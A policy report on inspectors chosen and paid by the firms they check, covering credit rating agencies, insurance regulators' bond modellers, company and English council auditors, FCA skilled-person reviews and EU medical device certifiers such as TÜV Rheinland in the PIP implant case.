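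GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment* reported that industry officials objected to the plan. The SEC published its report in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared assignment with two alternatives (changing the existing rules on sharing information with other agencies, or paying agencies differently) and recommended only a roundtable. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in 2013 and then chose not to write an assignment rule.

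The SEC's staff doubted that assigning agencies to issuers would do much to reduce the conflict of interest. An issuer who disliked the assigned agency's rating could still hire other agencies and publish their ratings too, and some agencies might refuse to join the scheme. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory could not replace the assigned auditor's report with a more favorable one.

The objection about extra ratings is only partly convincing. In the example above, the assigned agency's rating would be right on average, and investors would see it whatever else the issuer published. If the issuer bought two more opinions, investors could ignore them and avoid the inflation caused by shopping. But an investor who wanted a high grade to satisfy a capital rule might welcome them, so the scheme would also have needed a rule about which rating counted.

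Assignment might also have made some investors think the government stood behind the chosen agency's rating. Congress had told the SEC to study this danger, along with possible constitutional problems.

In June 2020 an SEC advisory subcommittee proposed the weaker step of having bondholders vote on whether to ratify the agency an issuer had selected. The original provision was still in the U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* in May 2026, but no board assigns agencies.

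### Disclosure and conflict rules

Congress and the SEC instead let issuers keep choosing their rating agencies and tried to control the effects. A 2006 law had already required registered agencies to disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the performance of their past ratings. Dodd-Frank added an SEC office dedicated to overseeing the agencies, exams for analysts and a requirement that at least half of an agency's directors be independent. It also let the SEC cancel an agency's registration.

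Later SEC rules, described in *Rating agencies must report on controls under new SEC rules*, require rating agencies' chief executives to report each year on internal controls. Each rating must also come with a statement that other business with the client did not influence it. But an analyst can sign this statement sincerely and still know which clients the agency most wants to keep.

The SEC also encourages agencies the issuer has not hired to publish their own ratings. These ratings come closer to a back-check, since the second agency has no fee from that issuer at stake. But the issuer will not pay for the work, and the agency may hope to be hired to rate the issuer's next deal.

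Dodd-Frank tried to make rating agencies liable for their mistakes, but the attempt failed almost at once. The law exposed them to the same liability as accountants and other experts whose statements appear in offering documents. The three large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities. This threatened to shut down the market, so the SEC indefinitely waived the requirement to include ratings, which would have triggered the liability. The waiver was still in effect in 2024. This suggests that inspectors can resist a penalty by refusing to work when a market depends on them.

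The problems persist. In its February 2024 report, the SEC listed nine cases in which agencies had failed to manage conflicts of interest adequately, eight findings of poor disclosure and six problems with internal controls.

### The insurance regulators' modeller

American state insurance regulators replaced ratings with assessments from a firm they had chosen. They coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). These rules require an insurer to hold capital to absorb losses on each bond it owns, and more capital for riskier bonds.

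When the agencies downgraded mortgage securities, insurers had to hold more capital against them. Life insurers held $145 billion of private residential mortgage securities at the end of 2008. The industry said its capital requirements had risen fivefold to $11 billion in the first half of 2009 and asked for relief, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009).

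In November 2009 NAIC picked PIMCO, a large investment manager, to reassess residential mortgage securities that insurers said the agencies had undervalued (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). According to NAIC's own account, the market had lost confidence in ratings and the agencies were downgrading aggressively. Regulators thus dropped the ratings when they had become too harsh for insurers, rather than in the years when they were too generous. PIMCO also managed bond investments itself, so it was hardly disinterested. BlackRock's modelling arm later took over the work (GlobalCapital, *Blackrock takes RMBS contract from Pimco for NAIC modelling*).

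The new system compared the losses the modeller expected on a bond with the bond's value on the insurer's books. If a bond has a face value of $100 and the modeller expects it to lose $30, an insurer that has already written it down to $70 can treat it as nearly riskless. If the bond instead loses $50, the insurer has a further $20 loss and hardly any capital set aside to cover it.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, criticize the reform because its capital cushions covered expected losses but not bad outcomes. By 2012 insurers had to hold $3.73 billion of capital against mortgage securities, about four-fifths less than the $19.36 billion the old system would have required.

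Insurers then held on to riskier securities. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that mortgage securities made up 40 per cent of insurers' high-yield (junk) holdings by 2015, mainly because insurers had become less willing to sell old securities with poor ratings. They traced this reluctance to the capital rules by comparing securities just either side of the reform's cut-off points. Financially weaker insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

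An NAIC spokesperson said in the Retirement Income Journal's *Private Equity's Annuity Edge* that regulators had wanted to avoid a fire sale, in which insurers all sell the same bonds at once. That worry was reasonable in 2009, but it does less to justify keeping capital cushions so small for years afterwards.

None of this shows that PIMCO or BlackRock biased their estimates to please insurers. Honest estimates would still have produced small capital cushions, because the regulators asked only about expected losses and not about worse outcomes. Taking the choice of assessor away from issuers could not fix this weak standard, which came from a change that the supervised insurers had pressed for.

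The regulators later tightened the test when an NAIC task force voted 11 to 2 for tougher modelling assumptions, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *NAIC Approves New Valuation Model for RMBS, CMBS Requiring Higher Capital Requirements*. But the modelled grades still let insurers hold less capital than agency ratings would, according to *NAICs Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (2026), a note from the asset manager AAM.

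### Private ratings and the rules in 2026

Having investors pay for ratings again would not necessarily make the ratings stricter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings tended to favour the client's investment position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Life insurers are a current example of investors who pay for ratings. They often buy private letter ratings, which only the paying party and the regulators can see.

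*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, after the NAIC proposed new capital charges in 2017. Insurers facing larger increases turned to private ratings more than the others did. If insurers had used these ratings to keep borrowers' information confidential, as they say, both groups should have used them about equally.

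The study covers about 86,000 securities that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, roughly 10,000 of them with private ratings. The privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference equalled about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. Investors demanded a larger premium than the extra default risk justified, but Drexler and Polacek attribute much of the excess to the difficulty of selling these bonds.

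NAIC's own analysts had found a similar gap. Among 109 securities that had moved to private ratings, nearly all the private ratings were higher than the analysts' assessments, by 2.74 notches on average. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the average as 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. NAIC withdrew the analysis in May 2025 during a dispute among the agencies.

State regulators still rely on rating agencies to assess most of insurers' bonds. Dodd-Frank told federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations, but it did not bind the states, and NAIC argues that using ratings lets its staff concentrate on checking the ratings. In August 2024, NAIC approved letting those staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, reported in June 2026 that NAIC had delayed the planned January start, but Drexler and Polacek describe the power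 as already in effect.

In September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). In October life insurers were resisting another change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

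NAIC also planned to extend its modelling to collateralised loan obligations, which repackage company loans much as CDOs repackaged mortgage debt. AAM's *A New Era for Insurer Investments* gives 31 December 2026 as the expected date of the change. The modelling would significantly raise the charges on lower-rated tranches, whereas in 2009 it lowered the charges on mortgage securities.

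## Company and council auditors: committees, inspectors and central appointment

A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, must give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. The auditor tests samples of the company's transactions and its internal controls. The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, much as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. Shareholders usually vote on the choice, but the ballot lists only one firm.

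Before 2002, the chief financial officer of an American company often chose the auditor in practice, though the auditor was supposed to check that officer's figures. Congress then gave the choice to a committee of directors. In England, a central body has for decades chosen the auditors for nearly all councils.

### Enron's auditor

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and a month later it went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

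Andersen's partners had seen the danger, and in February 2001 they discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off its Enron work, so Enron got rid of a critical reviewer without having to dismiss its auditor.

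Enron brought in well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. The Board of Agriculture had reasoned similarly when it trusted enclosure commissioners to protect their reputations. But partners in Houston ran the audit, and their careers depended heavily on Enron. Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers as regulators began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

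Enron already had an audit committee, a group of directors meant to oversee the accounts and the auditor. Its chair was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 1999 Andersen's lead partner told the committee that some of Enron's accounting pushed the limits, and nobody asked for a second opinion. Enron was also paying one member, Lord Wakeham, $72,000 a year as a consultant.

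### Committees, consulting and partners

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second huge fraud at an Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom. Under the Act the company still pays its auditor, but the audit committee must appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, a rule that would have disqualified Lord Wakeham.

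The committee's power is partly nominal. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed thirty experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), and many still saw management as a driving force in hiring and firing them. For *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (2013), Fiolleau and colleagues followed one large company as it chose a new auditor and found that managers dominated the process. Both studies are small, but the result is easy to understand, because committee members meet a few times a year, while the finance staff deal with the auditor constantly and know which firm they want.

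Congress also banned auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, financial system design and internal audit. The ban was meant to stop companies from rewarding a friendly audit with consulting contracts. The committee must approve most other services in advance, including tax advice.

Economists disagree about whether consulting corrupted audits in general. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies paying their auditors more for other work were more likely to report profits just at or above analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulated figures. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no consistent link between later corrections to a company's accounts and the fees it paid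 its auditor for financial systems or internal audit, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Corrections are the more direct sign of a bad audit, though errors that nobody finds are never corrected.

The third rule requires the partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies change their draft accounts. Auditors did so more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first year. In the United States, however, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and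 Tenure*, found little benefit from a fresh partner and no decline in quality over a partner's term.

The American result makes sense if the main pressure on a partner comes from the audit firm. A new partner may have no friends at the client, but the firm still wants to keep the account.

### Changing the whole firm

A further step would have been to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress first asked its investigators, now called the Government Accountability Office, to study the idea. They reported in 2003 that Fortune 1000 companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average. Nearly all the largest accounting firms expected the first year of a new audit to cost at least 20 per cent more than later years, and the investigators thought mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditors' independence. The American audit regulator raised the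 idea again in 2011. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid mandatory rotation, and the regulator dropped the plan.

Under European Union rules that took effect in 2016, a listed company must normally change its audit firm after ten years, although a member state may allow twenty if the company puts the audit out to tender, or twenty-four if two firms share it. The rules also cap an auditor's fees for permitted consulting at 70 per cent of its average audit fee.

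Limiting an auditor's term reduces what the auditor can lose by being honest. In the invented Gujarat example, an honest report cost the auditor 300 on average and a false pass cost 200. If only a fifth of the client's future fees were still to come, the honest report would cost 60. But early in a ten-year term, nearly all the fees are still to come, so the temptation to give a false pass is almost as strong as without a limit. The client also chooses the next firm, so auditors as a group still gain from being easy to work with.

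Italy has the longest experience, having required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the incoming firm worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in its first year and charged about 16 per cent less. It later recovered the money through higher fees. Reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. New auditors evidently need time to understand a company, as Duflo and colleagues had warned.

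Problems can stay hidden under a long-serving auditor. EY had audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade when, in June 2020, €1.9 billion of the company's supposed cash turned out not to exist. Doubts had intensified after Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, which reported that it could not verify much of the business. This second review helped even though the client had also chosen and paid KPMG. After the collapse, Germany abolished the option to extend an auditor's tenure beyond ten years.

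South Korea went further than requiring companies to rotate auditors. Since 2020, many listed companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years have had to accept one designated by the financial regulator for the next three. Audit fees rose, and companies have pressed for exemptions.

### An inspector for the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley's biggest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some proposals for auditing AI companies take as a model. It registers auditors of public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than a hundred such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The SEC appoints and can remove the board's members, and it approves the board's budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory annual fee on public companies, roughly in proportion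 to their market value. This kind of pooled fund should work, because the companies that pay into it have no say in who inspects their auditors.

A PCAOB inspection is a weaker back-check than those in Gujarat, because the inspectors do not redo the audit. They mostly read the auditor's files to see whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They pick most audits by risk and some at random, and try to keep the choice secret. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

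The research on inspections is more encouraging than that on committees or partner rotation. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments, including China's, refused access. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and allowed less manipulation of earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

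In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the public-company market after the Act, reducing audit capacity. The firms that left tended to do lower-quality audits, so investors probably lost little.

### The inspection results of 2026

The PCAOB's main published measure is the "Part I.A" rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In August 2026 the board released results for the six largest firms, based on inspections carried out in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, set them beside the two previous years:

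| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four firms audit about 80 per cent of the American market by value. Their combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year. Across all 143 firms the board inspected, the rate fell from 38 to 23 per cent, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

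A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own trade body, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings show how well firms comply with professional standards and are not meant as a full assessment of a firm. Skipping a test does no harm if the company's figures happen to be right, but the rate of deficient audits still matters because the skipped tests are the ones that would catch false accounts like Enron's.

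EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for twelve years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The odds of such a large fall happening by chance were about 1 in 14,000. Kramer suspects that the board or, less likely, the SEC removed findings after firms challenged them. The law keeps such challenges secret, and Kramer admits his theory is speculative.

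Kramer is suspicious because of what had happened to the board. The House had voted in 2025 to abolish it, although the Senate took the measure out. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The board's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at EY, the firm with the largest improvement. Neither the board nor the SEC has said whether the three stood aside from EY's case.

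Some evidence suggests otherwise. The acting chair was already reporting better preliminary results for the largest firms during 2025, months before the new chair arrived, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The Big Four's rate had also been as low as 12 per cent in 2020, before it rose to 26 per cent in 2022, so a single-digit rate is less unusual than a comparison with 2024 alone suggests. At foreign members of the global accounting networks, which the same board inspects, the rate rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent. If inspectors had become more lenient with everyone, that rate should have fallen too. These figures are consistent with either favours to the large American firms or a real improvement in their work.

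The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told Jha's publication that staff were still working out what had caused the results. Until they know, it would be unwise to treat the fall as proof either that the auditors have improved or that the PCAOB has been captured.

Other changes do point towards a gentler regulator. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). It has since proposed dropping a rule adopted in 2024 that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it was preparing to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

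Logothetis also wants inspectors to look at a firm's whole system of quality control instead of faults in particular audits. They would use the firm's own assessments to find risky clients, which Logothetis says could let them inspect more audits. This might catch the causes of bad work sooner. But inspectors would rely more on what the firm tells them about itself, and they would find it harder to prove that a firm has a bad culture than that it did a bad audit.

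The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In 2025 it was about $400 million. The PCAOB's fee protects it from the companies and auditors it deals with, but the SEC controls how much it may collect and who runs it. Accounting firms can therefore still try to influence their inspector by lobbying the SEC commissioners who appoint its board.

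### Who chooses the auditor of an English council

A public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English councils from 1983. Its own staff did most of the audits, and private firms did the rest. Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish it. The Commission handed all its audit work to private firms in 2012 and closed in 2015.

Parliament meant to let councils choose their own auditors, as companies do, but it also allowed them to join a central scheme, and nearly all did. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a non-profit company set up by the councils' association, runs the scheme. It invites firms to bid for groups of audits and appoints a firm to each council, so a council that dislikes its auditor's report cannot switch to another firm. PSAA also sets the fees, collects them from the councils and pays the firms.

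The scheme therefore had two of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for, assignment by an outsider and pooled fees, but its audits later fell far behind schedule. PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) records that auditors finished 12 per cent of the 2021–22 audits by the deadline, and 1 per cent of those for 2022–23. In September 2023 the backlog reached 918 audits. The UK government called the system "complex and dysfunctional" and said the backlog had partly dismantled its early warning system for councils in financial trouble.

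Low fees were a large part of the problem. PSAA cut its standard fees by 23 per cent in 2018, on top of earlier cuts. In Public Finance's *Quality assurance* (2025), David Heald, an emeritus professor at Glasgow, says that the government's mistake was to cut audit fees while private companies were paying more for theirs. Some firms that were registered to do council audits chose not to take any on. PSAA still managed to appoint an auditor for each of about 470 bodies, but an appointment did little good if the firm had no staff available to do the audit.

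Auditors also had more to do because, after several corporate scandals, the accounting regulator had pressed firms to do more work on how councils valued roads, buildings and pensions. Many councils were short of finance staff and produced poor draft accounts. The pandemic then caused further delays. The LGA, the councils' association, says that the crisis had complex causes. It has an interest in spreading the blame, since it set up PSAA and its members benefited from the low fees, but the number of causes supports its claim.

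*Administrative Paralysis*, by Brackley, Jose and colleagues at Sheffield and Copenhagen, puts more weight on privatisation. It traces the breakdown to the abolition of the Audit Commission and its replacement by a market with few suppliers. Its best evidence is the comparison with Scotland and Wales, where council audits did much better. Public bodies choose the auditors there too, so central appointment cannot by itself explain England's failure. But in both countries public employees do many of the audits, and they cannot leave the market when fees fall. The Audit Reform Lab, where the researchers work, wants England to rebuild a public audit staff.

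Nothing in this episode suggests that auditors went easy on councils to keep their business. The English reform had dealt with the problem of auditors' independence but made the problem of their capacity worse. Large American companies nearly always get an audit on time, and the argument there is about whether the auditor was too friendly.

A shortage of auditors can eventually weaken their independence too, because an appointing body can discipline a poor auditor only if it has another to appoint. PSAA had only a handful of willing firms and hundreds of late audits, so it could not drop a firm. When it invited new bids in 2022, it had to raise total fees by about 150 per cent.

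### Clearing the backlog without doing the audits

The government ended the backlog by setting deadlines, called backstops, for auditors to issue an opinion whether or not they had finished. Auditors who ran out of time issued a disclaimer stating that they had not seen enough evidence to form an opinion. By the first backstop, in December 2024, auditors had closed hundreds of old accounts with disclaimers.

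Punctuality recovered at once, with auditors issuing 92 per cent of opinions for 2024–25 by the February 2026 deadline. But of the 421 opinions issued by then, only 183 were clean and 190 were disclaimers, according to PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026). The rest carried some other reservation. Judged by its deadlines, the system looked repaired, but 45 per cent of the opinions gave the public no assurance.

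Disclaimers are also hard to clear, because each year's opening balance is the previous year's closing balance. If nobody checked last year's accounts, the next auditor starts from figures that may be wrong. Ministers had hoped to clear most disclaimers within two years, but the housing ministry (MHCLG), which oversees councils, conceded in its *Ministerial letter to local audit firms* that this was not achievable. The gaps also affect the national accounts. Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, refused for the third year running to sign off the combined accounts of the whole public sector.

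The Local Audit Office, a new public body, opened on 1 December 2026. It will appoint councils' auditors, oversee them and set their standards, taking over these duties in stages until April 2027 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). Ministers can also ask it to examine councils whose accounts are repeatedly late or inadequate, and it will publish a summary of its findings. PSAA's staff are due to move there, and Bill Butler chairs both bodies. In June, Butler told MPs that council audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

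Putting appointment and oversight in one place should make it clearer who is responsible when audits fail, but it does not create more auditors. MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), published the day before the launch, promised a more sustainable audit market and simpler accounts that would take less work to audit. The simpler accounts may help sooner, because training new auditors takes years.

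### When the regulator picks and the firm pays

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can demand a report on a bank, insurer or other firm it is worried about. A "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, writes the report. The firm under review may hire a reviewer whom the FCA approves. Since 2013 the FCA has also been able to hire the reviewer itself and bill the firm.

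The inspected firm pays under both routes, but under the first it can look for the most agreeable reviewer the regulator will accept. Barclays chose KPMG, with the regulator's approval, to review its offers of compensation to small businesses that had bought unsuitable interest-rate products. One customer, Holmcroft Properties, thought KPMG had approved an unfair offer and went to court. The judges ruled in 2016 that KPMG's decisions were not open to judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. Like many claimants before the enclosure commissioners, Holmcroft had no part in choosing who decided its case and no practical way to appeal.

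Both a bank under review and a regulator have appointed the consulting firm Promontory. Standard Chartered, a British bank, hired it to review transactions that might have broken American sanctions. In 2015 New York's financial regulator accused Promontory of softening its reports at the request of the bank or its lawyers, and Promontory paid $15 million to settle. By then the FCA had appointed it as the skilled person to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory reported widespread inappropriate treatment but cleared the bank of the most serious allegations. The contrast fits the results of Puig and Strezhnev's experiment with arbitrators, but the two jobs differed in too many ways to prove that the method of appointment caused it.

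Skilled person reviews have not suffered from the shortage of auditors that councils face. The FCA orders only dozens a year, and a bank under investigation has to pay what the work costs. But the reviewers have mixed loyalties, because many of them also sell advice to banks and want to keep doing so.

The FCA does not normally publish these reports. It released only a summary of Promontory's findings on the Royal Bank of Scotland. The small businesses read the full report in February 2018 because a committee of MPs published it.

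## Medical device and aircraft certifiers chosen by the manufacturer

A British bank that hires its own skilled person needs the regulator to accept that particular reviewer. The European Union's rule for medical devices is looser, because governments approve a list of certifying firms and a manufacturer can hire any of them that covers its kind of product. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, lets manufacturers' own employees certify much of a new design on its behalf.

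The European system shows what state approval of inspectors achieves when clients still choose among them, as AI developers would under some proposals for approved verification bodies. The American system shows how inspectors behave when they work inside the firm and can see almost everything, as a few evaluators now can at AI companies.

### The certifier of the PIP implants

Before selling a higher-risk device such as a pacemaker or a breast implant in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a firm that a member state has approved and "notified" to the European Commission. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from any member state and pays it under an ordinary contract. The state that approved the firm can withdraw its approval, and the firm could then no longer certify devices. Gujarat's old system was similar in that factories chose among auditors whom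 the pollution board had certified.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades, according to Reuters. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women received PIP implants, some of which ruptured and leaked. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and the company closed. A court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

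PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It reviewed PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures and records PIP used to control production. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Mas told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the evidence from TÜV.

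Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV argued its job was to inspect only the manufacturing process, not the implants. TÜV later called the fraud "undetectable". But according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), French appeal judges pointed out that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, which could be checked without a laboratory.

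Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each takes 300 grams of gel, so the factory needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. A certifier who finds invoices for only three tonnes knows something is wrong without opening an implant. PIP might have forged its invoices too, but one call to the supplier would have exposed that.

Nobody has shown that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its fees, and TÜV joined the criminal case against PIP's managers as a victim. Letting manufacturers choose their certifier may have weakened oversight less directly, because a notified body that read invoices and arrived unannounced, when the rules did not clearly require either, would have taken more of its clients' time and money than its competitors did. Some competitors required very little of their clients. In 2012, undercover reporters for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily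 Telegraph* offered several notified bodies the plans for a fictitious hip implant with known, dangerous flaws. At least one, in Slovakia, was ready to approve it.

The American drug and device regulator, which PIP had not chosen, inspected the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about serious faults in how it made its saltwater-filled implants. These were different implants and different faults, so the visit does not prove that TÜV could have found the industrial silicone. But it shows that one visit by an outside inspector could find serious problems while TÜV was certifying PIP.

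### What the courts asked of a certifier

PIP was bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women sought them from TÜV instead, as AP reported. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay back their compensation. In 2018 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal ruling and ordered a new hearing. In a separate case, a court had ordered TÜV to pay €60 million towards possible compensation for 20,000 women, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

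The German courts had mostly sided with TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008, argued that TÜV would have caught the fraud if it had read PIP's records, tested its products and made unannounced visits. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. The European court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to do any of this, but had to act if it found evidence that a device might not comply.

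This is a weak standard, because a certifier that doesn't read records or test products will seldom come across such evidence. The ruling did establish that certifiers are there to protect patients as well as serve manufacturers. But the court left each country to decide whether a patient could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later.

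In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence relied on the missing gel when it ordered TÜV in February 2021 to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, or about €40 million. Other French appeal courts reached very different decisions the same year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). In two rulings in 2024, the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the facts (summarised in Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

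By then PIP had been closed for fourteen years. A notified body deciding in 2005 how closely to inspect a client could hardly have predicted any of this, so the threat of a lawsuit probably did little to make certifiers stricter then, though it may do more now.

### Stricter approval after 2017

The EU replaced its rules in 2017 with the Medical Devices Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. Every notified body had to apply for approval again. Under the old rules a certifier needed only its own government's approval, and a manufacturer anywhere in the EU could then hire it. One lenient government could therefore weaken the whole system. The regulation requires a joint assessment, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine the applicant alongside its national authority. (The EU had begun doing this in 2013, in response to PIP.)

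Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products, on top of a yearly audit. A lead auditor generally may not stay with the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For some of the riskiest implants, an EU panel of experts can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but its review is a rare case of rechecking a judgement rather than a measurement.

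The regulation also makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused.

The stricter approval process was slow, and about eighty notified bodies had worked under the old rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) give the number approved under the new regulation, along with running totals for the members of Team-NB, the certifiers' association:

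| End of year | Approved notified bodies | Applications to members | Certificates from members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Some of the growth in the last two columns comes from new members joining, but there is also a real backlog, since by the end of 2025 members had issued only about 54 certificates for every 100 applications. In a Commission survey released in August 2025, 60 per cent of notified bodies said that certifying a quality system and a product together usually took 13 to 18 months, and another 29 per cent said 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers are partly responsible, since they held the file for 58 per cent of that time on average, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

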